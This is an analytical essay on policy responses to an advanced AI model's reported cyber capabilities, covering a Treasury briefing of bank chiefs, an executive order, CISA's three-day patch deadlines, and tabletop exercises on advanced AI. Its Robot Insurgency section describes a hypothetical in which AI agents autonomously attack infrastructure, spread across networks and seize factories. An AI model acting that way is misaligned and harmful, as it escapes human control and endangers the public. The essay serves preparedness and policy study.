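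### What Anthropic claimed

On 26 March, a configuration error exposed thousands of Anthropic's unpublished files, including a draft post about its new model. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* (2026), the draft predicted a wave of models that could "exploit vulnerabilities in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic made the official announcement on 7 April.

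Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It held the model back from the public and gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could secure important software first. It called this effort Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, presented the technical case and described some of the flaws in detail. In one example, Anthropic's security team compromised a browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

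Withholding details of unrepaired flaws is sensible, because publishing them would help attackers. But it meant that a bank's security chief could not check the total. AISI independently tested a related skill on a simulated company network. The results support the claim that Mythos Preview could carry out an attack, but the tests didn't measure how many unknown flaws it could find in browsers.

Marcus argued that the panic was misplaced, partly on the basis of success rates, but these matter less here because someone hunting for flaws can discard the failed searches. A better reason for caution is that an attacker who finds a flaw must still reach a vulnerable machine, build an attack that works on it and get past any other defences. The word "thousands" doesn't indicate how many flaws would still be useful after those steps.

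### The meeting at the Treasury

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met bank chief executives at the Treasury in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) lists those they summoned as Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. OODA Loop reports that all five attended. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, the one bank named as having access to the model, could not attend.

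Most of what is known about the meeting comes from unnamed people, who told Bloomberg that Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models, and to take precautions. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying that Bessent "went through the cyber risks to make sure that they were aware of them". Bloomberg's account doesn't mention a deadline, an estimate of how many attacks to expect, or any specific measure the banks had to take.

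Regulators class all the banks involved as systemically important, meaning that the failure of one could damage the wider financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials were worried about the whole system, and that the meeting wasn't part of the Trump administration's existing dispute with Anthropic. The meeting probably communicated urgency, but it was a broad warning of the kind that Dahl found seldom leads to action. The banks declined to comment on the meeting.

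The meeting was also improvised. Many of the executives happened to be in Washington for a gathering of the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the biggest lenders. A standing procedure would specify whom officials must warn, how soon, and what the recipients must report back. It would also cover smaller banks, which were not at this meeting but may run the same browsers and operating systems. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) refers readers to Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein's analysis of the government's later AI order, "AI Governance by Phone Call", a title that would also suit the bank meeting. Improvising may have saved time, since Bessent and Powell delivered their warning on the day of the announcement and a formal notice to every bank could have taken much longer.

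Other countries' central banks reacted within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks and financial firms that Friday to discuss Mythos, and the *Telegraph* reported that the Bank of England would meet bank and insurance executives. Supervisors already require banks to hold some capital against cyberattacks and other operational risks. Banks have sometimes resisted these requirements, arguing that such risks are hard to measure. To raise the requirements because of Mythos, a supervisor would need to estimate how often attacks would succeed and how much each would cost. A count of zero-days gives neither figure, so supervisors can call a meeting much more easily than they can change a capital requirement.

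### Executive Order 14409

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. He signed it on 2 June. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the final text as narrower than the version he was due to sign in May. Pompilio's article describes it as nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May. Both can be true if there was more than one draft.

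The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, gave the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to issue directives that would "expedite and prioritize" the defence of civilian federal systems. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the repairs. The government's personnel office had 60 days to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists. The order does not mention Mythos or set a deadline for patching.

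The order also sets up an incomplete threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order left the cut-off to be set later and gave officials 60 days to develop the test. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing, so a developer whose model crosses the threshold doesn't have to do anything.

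The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review period is too short. It also notes that the administration has gone further in at least one case, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers can decline to take part but could still face a compulsory order, which makes it hard for anyone to plan.

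Funding is another weakness of the order. It relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in the 2027 financial year. The research service found it unclear how the government would pay for the clearinghouse or for the extra cybersecurity help the order promises to states and local authorities.

### How the directive sets a deadline

CISA issued its directive eight days after the order, more than three weeks before it was due. The previous directive, from 2021, was based on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that agencies had 14 days to fix each listed flaw, or six months for older ones.

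CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaces this with four yes-or-no questions. Can outsiders reach the affected machine over a public network? Is the flaw in the catalogue? Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit the flaw? Would the attacker gain total rather than partial control? CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every numbered flaw, and each agency must answer the first for its own machines. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the result for all 16 combinations, which the table below rearranges.

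| Flaw and machine | Partial control, can't automate | Partial control, can automate | Total control, can't automate | Total control, can automate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in catalogue, not exposed | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |
| Not in catalogue, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In catalogue, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and investigation |
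| In catalogue, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and investigation | 3 days and investigation |

A flaw that meets any three of the four criteria has a three-day deadline, though some summaries use one that meets all four as their example. Five combinations of criteria lead to this deadline, and in three of them the agency must also investigate whether attackers have already broken into the machine, because patching the flaw won't remove them.

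One combination of criteria carries a three-day deadline even when nobody has reported an attack that uses the flaw. This differs from the 2021 rule, which required evidence of exploitation. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), former CISA director Jen Easterly argues that defenders of widely used, internet-facing products have less and less time to wait for such evidence. The directive is only partly in line with her position, because an exposed flaw that isn't in the catalogue and meets only one of the other two criteria still gets 14 days.

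*US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that agencies can meet a deadline by repairing the vulnerable software or equipment, disabling it or taking it off the internet. The limit is three calendar days, so an agency that learns of a flaw on Friday may have to finish by Monday. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, describes CISA's recommended timetable for the most urgent cases. Within two hours of a flaw entering the catalogue, staff should work out whether it needs the fastest response and call in the right team. Within 24 hours they should save evidence and install critical patches, and by the end of the third day have a report on whether anyone got in.

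The two-hour step alone affects staffing. An agency whose security staff work office hours would miss it on most nights and weekends. Covering one post at all hours takes 168 hours a week, more than four people can work at 40 hours each, even without holidays or sick leave.

### One per cent of the flaws

CISA designed the directive to save work as well as speed it up. It analysed one large agency and found that only 1 per cent of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day tier, while 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, as saying that this should free up time for the most urgent repairs. That is a good argument for setting priorities, and it helps answer the warning in SC Media that a 72-hour limit would turn every flaw with a high severity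 score into an emergency. Severity scores aren't among the directive's four criteria, and most combinations of those criteria don't lead to a three-day deadline.

The number of urgent repairs also depends on how many vulnerabilities an agency has. An agency with 200,000 open vulnerabilities would have 2,000 urgent ones if the share were 1 per cent. If AI doubled the number of flaws that researchers and attackers find, and the proportions stayed the same, it would have 4,000. Other agencies may also differ from the one that CISA analysed, especially if more of their machines face the internet. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent.

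AI could also change the proportions, because one of the four questions is about automation. CERT/CC defines a flaw as automatable when attackers can reliably automate the first four stages of an attack, from finding the target to exploiting the flaw. If AI agents made this possible for every flaw, the deadline would shorten in six of the eight combinations where automation isn't possible now. Both combinations that can wait for an upgrade would move to 60 days, so all of the 60 per cent that CISA counted as deferrable would have a deadline.

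Much therefore depends on how CISA interprets "reliably". A model that breaks in three times out of ten isn't reliable in the ordinary sense, but that may be enough for an attacker who runs it against thousands of machines. If CISA waits for a much higher success rate before calling a flaw automatable, agencies will keep the longer deadlines while the risk rises. If it counts every flaw that an AI agent has ever exploited, the urgent tier could become so full that the directive no longer helps agencies decide what to repair first.

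### Whether Mythos caused the change

CISA itself gives AI as one of several reasons for the deadlines, and it refers to AI in general rather than to Mythos. It warns that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a patch comes out. It also cites persistent attacks by hostile groups, some backed by foreign states, and the frequent use of known flaws in those attacks.

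Elsewhere, officials linked the directive to AI more directly. Satter reports that Butera told reporters CISA meant it as a first response to the "increased capabilities" of new AI models. In a blog post quoted by Paubox, CISA called the directive "a major stride toward addressing the cybersecurity risks posed by AI advancements". Insurance Journal's *CISA Weighs Cutting Deadlines to Fix Digital Flaws Amid Worries Over AI* (2026), a Reuters story from early May, reports that officials were considering a three-day limit because they feared that hackers would use tools such as Mythos. The story names Nick Andersen, CISA's acting head, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as the people discussing the limit.

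This is good evidence that models like Mythos helped bring about the new deadlines. There is much less reason to credit the bank meeting, because the Treasury and the Federal Reserve held it for companies that the directive doesn't cover. The executive order may also have mattered less than its timing suggests. CISA said the directive reflected the order's priorities, but *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Push Federal Agencies Toward Faster Vulnerability Patching* (Smith, 2026) found that several new entries in the catalogue already had three-day deadlines by mid-May. The order probably gave presidential backing to a change already under way.

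Organisations were falling behind on fixing known flaws, which also gave CISA a reason to change its rules that had little to do with any new model.

### Deadlines and capacity

Butera and his colleague Jonathan Spring cited Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* when they announced the directive. The report found that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time for a full repair rose to 43 days, about three times the 14-day limit in the 2021 directive and about 14 times the new three-day limit. These figures cover organisations of many kinds, so federal agencies may do better or worse.

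A shorter deadline can help if agencies were leaving urgent repairs until late in the two weeks allowed, but not if they lack the people to make the repairs faster. A hypothetical agency that can repair 100 machines a day and discovers a dangerous flaw on 1,200 of them needs 12 days, which would have met the old deadline. To finish in three, it would have to repair 400 a day, even if its staff had little to do for the rest of the month. Putting off minor repairs would free staff for the emergency but wouldn't quadruple their number. The agency could disconnect the machines instead, as long as nobody needs the services that run on them.

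Patching quickly also has risks. SC Media's commentary warns that installing patches without proper testing can cause serious outages, and that security staff are already burnt out. A bad update can shut down a hospital or a benefits office, just as an attack can. Rushing a patch is usually less risky than leaving a flaw that attackers can exploit automatically on an exposed machine, but this is much less clear for the flaws in the 14-day tier.

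CISA (2026) also requires agencies to identify and label every machine that outsiders can reach, and to confirm their exposed internet addresses every quarter. Tenable considers continuous tracking of exposure the most demanding new requirement, because a machine's deadline can shorten as soon as it moves onto the public internet. Tenable sells software for this purpose, so it has an interest in stressing the difficulty, but its reasoning is sound, since an agency that takes a week to discover a machine can't repair it within three days.

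The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also points out that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are using before CISA has added them to the catalogue. Anthropic's most alarming claim was about flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, and the directive can't protect an agency from an attacker who finds one of these first.

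The directive becomes useful once a developer has repaired a flaw. Attackers can then compare the new version of the software with the old one to work out what changed, and attack everyone who hasn't updated. If Project Glasswing succeeds, developers will release many repairs, and agencies will have to install them faster than attackers can study them. The directive tells agencies which repairs to install first, but it doesn't limit how many can arrive in a week. The Treasury's clearinghouse could help by coordinating the releases if it has enough money and staff.

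The deadlines are mostly advisory outside the federal government. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, will require providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December, and other contractors may have similar terms in their contracts. CISA encourages private companies to follow the same approach. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, told CyberScoop that India and the United Kingdom had issued similar guidance. CISA does not set deadlines for the banks whose chief executives went to the Treasury on 7 April.

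### From the briefing to the full deadline

The table shows how long each step took, counting from the announcement and the bank meeting.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Insurance Journal carries the report that officials are considering a three-day limit | 27 |
| 15 May | Smith reports that some catalogue entries already have one | 38 |
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | 56 |
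| 10 June | CISA issues the directive | 64 |
| 9 August | Agencies must have updated their repair processes | 124 |
| 7 December | Agencies must meet all the new deadlines | 244 |

Sixty-four days is quick for a government, but agencies then have another 180 days to prepare, almost three quarters of the total. The delay was shorter in practice for the most urgent flaws, because by mid-May CISA had begun setting three-day deadlines for individual entries.

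AI models kept improving in the meantime. Over 244 days, their time horizon on cyber tasks would double on AISI's slower estimate of growth and more than triple on its faster one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model with Critical cyber capability, 95 days before the full deadline. An agency that prepared for Mythos Preview would therefore finish after stronger models had arrived. CISA could have set an earlier deadline, but agencies that need to hire staff and build inventories can't do that work much faster.

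Beardsley doubts that more than a hundred agencies can manage a three-day deadline today. How much the public learns about compliance will depend on what the government publishes. Under CISA's 2021 directive, *BOD 22-01*, senior officials received an annual report on progress across agencies. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies had to report the status of listed flaws but faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

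A useful compliance figure would give both the number of three-day repairs due and the share that agencies completed on time, because 95 per cent could mean 19 repairs out of 20 or 1,900 out of 2,000. It would also count the machines that agencies found only after the deadline. Without that count, an agency with a poor inventory could report better results than one that knows about all its machines.

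## Tabletop exercises on advanced AI

Published accounts of the April 2026 Treasury meeting describe bank chiefs hearing a warning but not making decisions. In a tabletop exercise, participants have to decide what they would do in an invented crisis, and some discover that they don't know whom to call or what the law lets them order.

RAND has run these exercises in a series called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers disagree about the definition. Girven counted 52 sessions in about a year, based on nine scenarios with names such as Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise. Players spent a total of more than 1,400 hours in the sessions, which works out to 13 or 14 people per two-hour session.

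### How a Day After exercise works

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format of a RAND exercise. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president during a crisis. Each player represents a department and its interests, but needn't imitate the person who holds the job. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and runs the meeting. Nobody has to prepare, so RAND can repeat the exercise with many groups.

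The exercise has two turns. In each, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The players then discuss their goals, consider options that RAND presents as their staffs' work, and recommend a course of action to the president. The crisis usually gets worse in the second turn, and at the end the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first response. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

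RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players' decisions in the first don't affect the second. No one assesses whether those decisions would have stopped the attack. Note-takers record what the players argued about, which tools they wished they had and which plans they wished someone had written. RAND analysts compare the notes from several sessions of the same scenario and publish one after-action report.

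### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times within two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, the players learn that a huge cyberattack has hit robots, drones, self-driving vehicles and the computers that control water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players have to decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

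The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

What the players wanted to do depended heavily on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in the response |
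|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

The players realised that they couldn't combine these responses, because a government mobilising against China in the Taiwan Strait could hardly ask for China's help with locking down networks at the same time. They therefore wanted the government to be able to identify an attacker much faster. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps may be more useful than faster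 identification, because even a well-funded investigation can take too long or name the wrong culprit.

In all four sessions, players wanted to shut down only the machines most at risk, but they doubted that the government could do it. The government would need to know which machines were in use and get help from the companies that owned or built them, some of which were abroad. Some players thought that off switches would have to be physical, since an infected machine might not respond to a command. Players also wanted a list of infrastructure to disconnect first. They didn't have one, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is far too broad to identify individual facilities, such as a particular pumping station.

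Once they knew they were facing a rogue AI, players in every session wanted to attack it but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing that the two governments had set up before the crisis. In two sessions, players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would lead them to wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

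Every group's plans for the second turn relied on large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments. Only one of the four groups pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications network, so much of this coordination might be impossible. This is a good argument for running a scenario more than once, because the other three groups would have left with plans that depended on that network.

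### How much weight the requests can bear

Fifty people took part in the four sessions, 33 of them analysts from RAND and other research organisations. One session had 11 current or former government officials and no analysts, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

When these groups agree that the government has no plan for something, they may just not know about the plan. A junior analyst, for example, is unlikely to have seen a classified plan for disconnecting the power grid. Each request in the report is therefore best read as a question for the responsible department, which can check whether the plan or legal power exists. If it exists, the exercise has still revealed a problem, because people who might need it haven't heard of it.

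Agreement between groups is also weaker evidence than it looks. RAND withheld the attacker's identity and listed attribution among the decisions for the first turn, so every group was bound to discuss attribution. If RAND had named the attacker but hidden how many machines were infected, the players might have asked for a faster way to count them. The four sessions do show that the best responses to different attackers conflict with each other, which RAND didn't build into the exercise so directly.

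A request is more convincing when it recurs in different scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then a leading US company claims to have reached AGI itself and asks Washington for support. This crisis is very different from the one in Robot Insurgency. Nobody has been killed, and the players have to judge whether the technical claims are true. But players in both exercises wanted the government to be able to analyse advanced AI quickly. The same organisation designed both scenarios, so its assumptions may explain some of the overlap, but the need arises naturally in each.

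Players in RAND's Viral Uplift scenario instead asked most for better disease surveillance and early warning. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus generated with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether AI amplifies existing biological threats or changes them completely, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who would misuse them.

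Disease surveillance would also help against a natural outbreak, so a government can justify paying for it without settling what AI will do. But how much surveillance it needs depends on the scale of the threat. A laboratory network that can handle one unfamiliar virus might fail if three groups released different ones in the same month, and a request for "enhanced" surveillance doesn't specify which situation the network should be prepared for.

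### Three European cabinets

In 2026, RAND Europe ran exercises in this format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK's AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials in each country acted as cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers' government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset.

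In the first turn, the government had some influence over FlowGPT's developer. The second turn introduced a rival open-weight model with equivalent abilities and few safety restrictions. Pressuring the developer would no longer deprive the criminals of a capable model, so the officials had to consider other measures, such as better defences. This change was more demanding than making the attacks bigger, because it showed that a response can stop working even when the government carries it out well.

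The officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had not agreed how fast and widespread AI-enabled attacks must be to count as a national crisis rather than a routine problem, and after the exercise they wanted escalation thresholds settled in advance. They also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis.

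The officials depended on whatever the developer chose to tell them about the model. They concluded that governments need their own technical staff to evaluate AI, and that public funding and contracts could give governments leverage to demand more from developers. AISI, which helped develop the exercises, employs such staff, so one of the organisers had a stake in this conclusion. The conclusion is still reasonable, and it fits the results of RAND's US exercises. The officials also found that specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk was more useful than a broad warning, much as Dahl found when he studied surprise attacks.

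The debate over whether there was a crisis is the most useful finding for planners because it shows how a government could lose time even if it detected every attack. But we can't tell how much. Officials who argue for 30 minutes of a two-hour exercise might take a day or a week to settle the question in a real event, or they might stop arguing as soon as a hospital closes.

### A longer game with more of the future in it

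Intelligence Rising is a game that Shahar Avin, a Cambridge researcher, began as an unnamed project and developed with colleagues at several universities. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk writes in *Intelligence Rising* that the game should let decision-makers test their assumptions and get a stronger sense of what the gradual development of AI could mean. It has five versions, including an online role-playing game and an educational board game.

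Players act as the leaders of governments and AI companies. Over several turns, they choose what to research, which policies to adopt, and whether to cooperate or compete with rivals. More powerful AI therefore arrives partly because of their choices, and a team that races ahead can push the others to do the same. In a Day After exercise, by contrast, the dangerous system already exists when play begins.

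*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The facilitators report that races between players tended to destabilise the simulated world, that international agreements often emerged but were hard to keep, and that cybersecurity was critical. They also believe the game gives players a sense of how fast and how far AI capabilities could change.

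That last claim is plausible. Watching weak systems become powerful in an afternoon gives players an experience that a graph can't, and the extra hours let consequences build up. But the same people ran the games and judged what players got from them. The rules also determine how quickly research produces results. If progress in the game is too fast or too slow, players will come away with a vivid but wrong impression and have no way to notice the error.

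The sample is also weak evidence of how ministers would behave. The facilitators recruited players mostly by word of mouth, from circles interested in AI strategy and AI risk. Twenty-one of the games took place in the UK, eight online and seven in the United States. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. These players were probably quicker to take the premise seriously than a typical cabinet would be.

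### Generals, legislators and companies

The US Army used its exercise of 27 April 2026 partly to find products. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) reports that 14 executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike spent half a day at the Pentagon. In the scenario, an adversary in a future Indo-Pacific crisis uses AI to attack Army networks continuously, changing its methods faster than human defenders can respond. The Army asked the executives to identify existing AI tools that could help.

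Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* (2026) calls the event a wargame but says it was closer to a seminar. Each executive suggested how to handle the conflict, and then officers and officials asked questions. Nobody simulated the attacks in detail. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said he wrote down 19 things to work on, none of them a product. He thought it unrealistic to tell people to "patch faster" against AI agents. This view is in tension with CISA's three-day deadlines six weeks later. He wanted the Army to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents that defend networks with little human supervision, and whether to accept more in wartime.

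His question is a good one, and the exercise seems to have raised it at a senior level. But many of the people in the room worked for companies that sell AI or cyber defence, so they had a commercial interest in concluding that humans are too slow and that the Army should give software more freedom to act. The scenario assumed that humans are too slow, so the discussion couldn't test that claim. The Army hoped to try promising tools within 30 to 90 days, and those trials could show whether software stops attacks that people miss.

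CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game that the think tank ran for a bipartisan group of members of Congress on 21 July 2026. The lawmakers played the US government in a crisis over Taiwan set in summer 2027. Their opponent was an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, which CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Because the agent responded to what the lawmakers did, the event was a small wargame.

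Each side divided a limited supply of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI or information, such as logistics software and sensor data. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The lawmakers spread their tokens widely, while Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. In later moves, Red Kraken kept attacking ports, targeted the technology companies that serve shippers, and finally corrupted the data in undefended logistics software.

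The lawmakers could learn from this that a clever attacker looks for whatever they have left exposed, including commercial services that the military depends on. But the scoring rule also favoured an attacker who concentrated its tokens. Suppose each side has 20 tokens (an invented number) and the defenders put two on each of the ten targets. An attacker who puts five on each of four targets wins all four, while the defenders win none of the other six because they lead there by only two. So the scoring rule may have produced part of what the lawmakers saw as Chinese strategy.

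CSIS concludes that the game showed how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing, and wants Congress to fund more games like it. But a single game can't show how accurate the imitation was, since nobody knows what Beijing would have done. The agent was also trained on documented operations, and most of what is publicly known about Chinese hacking comes from campaigns that people ran at human speed. An agent that imitates them well may therefore understate how quickly a future campaign could move.

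Companies and finance ministries are also holding or planning exercises. Axios reported in October 2026 that AI developers had rehearsed handling a public backlash against AI after a disaster. Such rehearsals may be sensible for a company, but they do little to help a bank or water utility restore service. G7 governments agreed the same month to hold exercises on AI threats to finance. These exercises would be most useful if they included smaller banks.

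### Why speed and scale rarely get tested

Most of these exercises are good at finding missing information, contacts and powers. For example, participants may discover that none of them knows who can order a shutdown, and record the gap. This is useful even if the scenario is implausible, since the same legal question could arise in a more ordinary emergency.

Tabletop exercises are much less suited to showing how much work AI systems can do at once. In a Day After exercise, RAND decides what the AI can do and how far it has spread, so players don't have to work out how many attacks a test result implies, notice that the number is rising or discover that their response team is too small. A player could leave Robot Insurgency very worried about rogue AI but with no better idea of whether a national team should expect ten intrusions a day or 10,000.

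RAND also sets its scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead but tells players to assume that technology and security weaknesses will be much as they are today, except where the scenario specifies otherwise. This keeps a two-hour discussion manageable. But if the time horizon of AI models doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold in 12 months and almost 23-fold in 18. Players who picture today's technology plus one new threat aren't practising for conditions in which attackers, defenders and ordinary businesses have all changed.

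Playing in turns mostly hides how fast events move. In Robot Insurgency, a week passes between turns whether the players decided quickly or spent the first hour arguing. If infected machines doubled every day, that week would multiply them by 128, but the players would experience it as a break in the conversation. They can say they need to identify attackers "rapidly" without finding out whether that means an hour or five days.

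Two Moonshots and the European exercises come closer to these questions. In Two Moonshots, the players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who believed the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action that bypassed the government's normal procedures. In the European exercises, officials argued directly about how fast and widespread attacks had to be to count as a crisis. None of the players found out whether their sense of speed or scale was right.

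A facilitator could easily add some time pressure by advancing the scenario one day for every ten minutes of discussion. Suppose the scenario begins with 50 intrusions a day, and the number doubles every two days. A group that takes an hour to agree on who the attacker is will then face 400 intrusions a day. These figures are invented, and a real exercise would need to try several growth rates because nobody knows the right one, but the players would at least see how much the attack grew while they talked.

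### The case for exploring without predicting

The designers don't claim to forecast what will happen. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when people don't yet know which factors in a problem matter or how they relate. They also think AGI's effects are too large and uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly through laws passed in advance, and that policy will more likely develop in response to particular crises. If so, it makes sense to expose many kinds of people to many possible crises and see which questions come up.

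An exercise can expose the lack of a shutdown plan even if its scenario has the wrong attacker, so Robot Insurgency can be useful even though robots are unlikely to seize factories next year. It is also fair to expect less of a two-hour discussion than of a week-long simulation with hundreds of staff, which few senior officials would have time to attend.

But the word "preparedness" also implies that an exercise will help officials respond better. RAND can show that an exercise generated questions by publishing them, but someone has to check whether officials' responses improve. Even an exercise described as exploratory could make players worse prepared if it left them with a false sense of how fast events move.

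For later RAND sessions, Smith and colleagues suggest giving some groups the ability to identify the attacker quickly, or better-protected infrastructure, to see how much these would help. If RAND randomly assigned similar groups to different versions, it could compare their decisions. The four published sessions don't allow this comparison because the groups differed in experience and RAND made small changes to the scenario and options along the way.

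### Whether participants learn anything measurable

No published study appears to have compared what participants in an advanced-AI exercise believed or decided before it with what they believed or decided afterwards. RAND's facilitators ask players to reconsider their first response at the end of the session, but by then the players know how the story continues. For example, anyone who had threatened China would probably regret it after learning that an AI agent was responsible. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising said in 2024 that an evaluation of participants was still to come.

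The closest available measurement comes from a public event about AI risk at Harvard University rather than from an exercise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares how likely 89 people thought an existential catastrophe from AI was before and after the event. The average estimate rose by 6 percentage points. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one afterward, and six gave a lower one.

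Participants who knew less about the subject beforehand were more likely to raise their estimates. Only two of the most knowledgeable participants changed theirs, and both lowered them, but two people are too few to show a trend. Familiarity with the subject had no clear relationship to the estimates before the event, but afterwards participants who were more familiar with it tended to give lower ones. A single average would have hidden this difference, which matters when planning a session for both experts and newcomers.

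The study shows that a short event can change what some people say about AI risk, at least immediately afterwards. It can't show that the higher estimates were more accurate, because nobody knows the true probability. Similarly, if an exercise's organisers asked ministers only whether they felt more worried or better informed, the answers wouldn't show whether the ministers' views had become more accurate.

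Organisers could instead ask players for written estimates of future intrusions, as a briefer could, and also ask how many intrusions the national team can handle and how long legal approval for a shutdown takes. Players could answer before the session, afterwards with different numbers in the questions, and again three months later. To separate the effect of the exercise from that of the briefing inside it, half the group could first receive only the briefing. The written answers would take perhaps ten minutes of a two-hour session. They would show whether a minister who understands that AI attacks can double every few days also knows that legal approval for a shutdown takes a month.

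## Opponents and outcomes in wargames and live exercises

Unlike most tabletop exercises, a wargame uses adjudication to decide what each move achieves. Players can therefore learn from their mistakes, but only if the rules give those mistakes consequences. If a hospital's defences stop nine attacks in ten under the rules, however many arrive, players will never see those defences collapse.

### Rules, umpires and computer models

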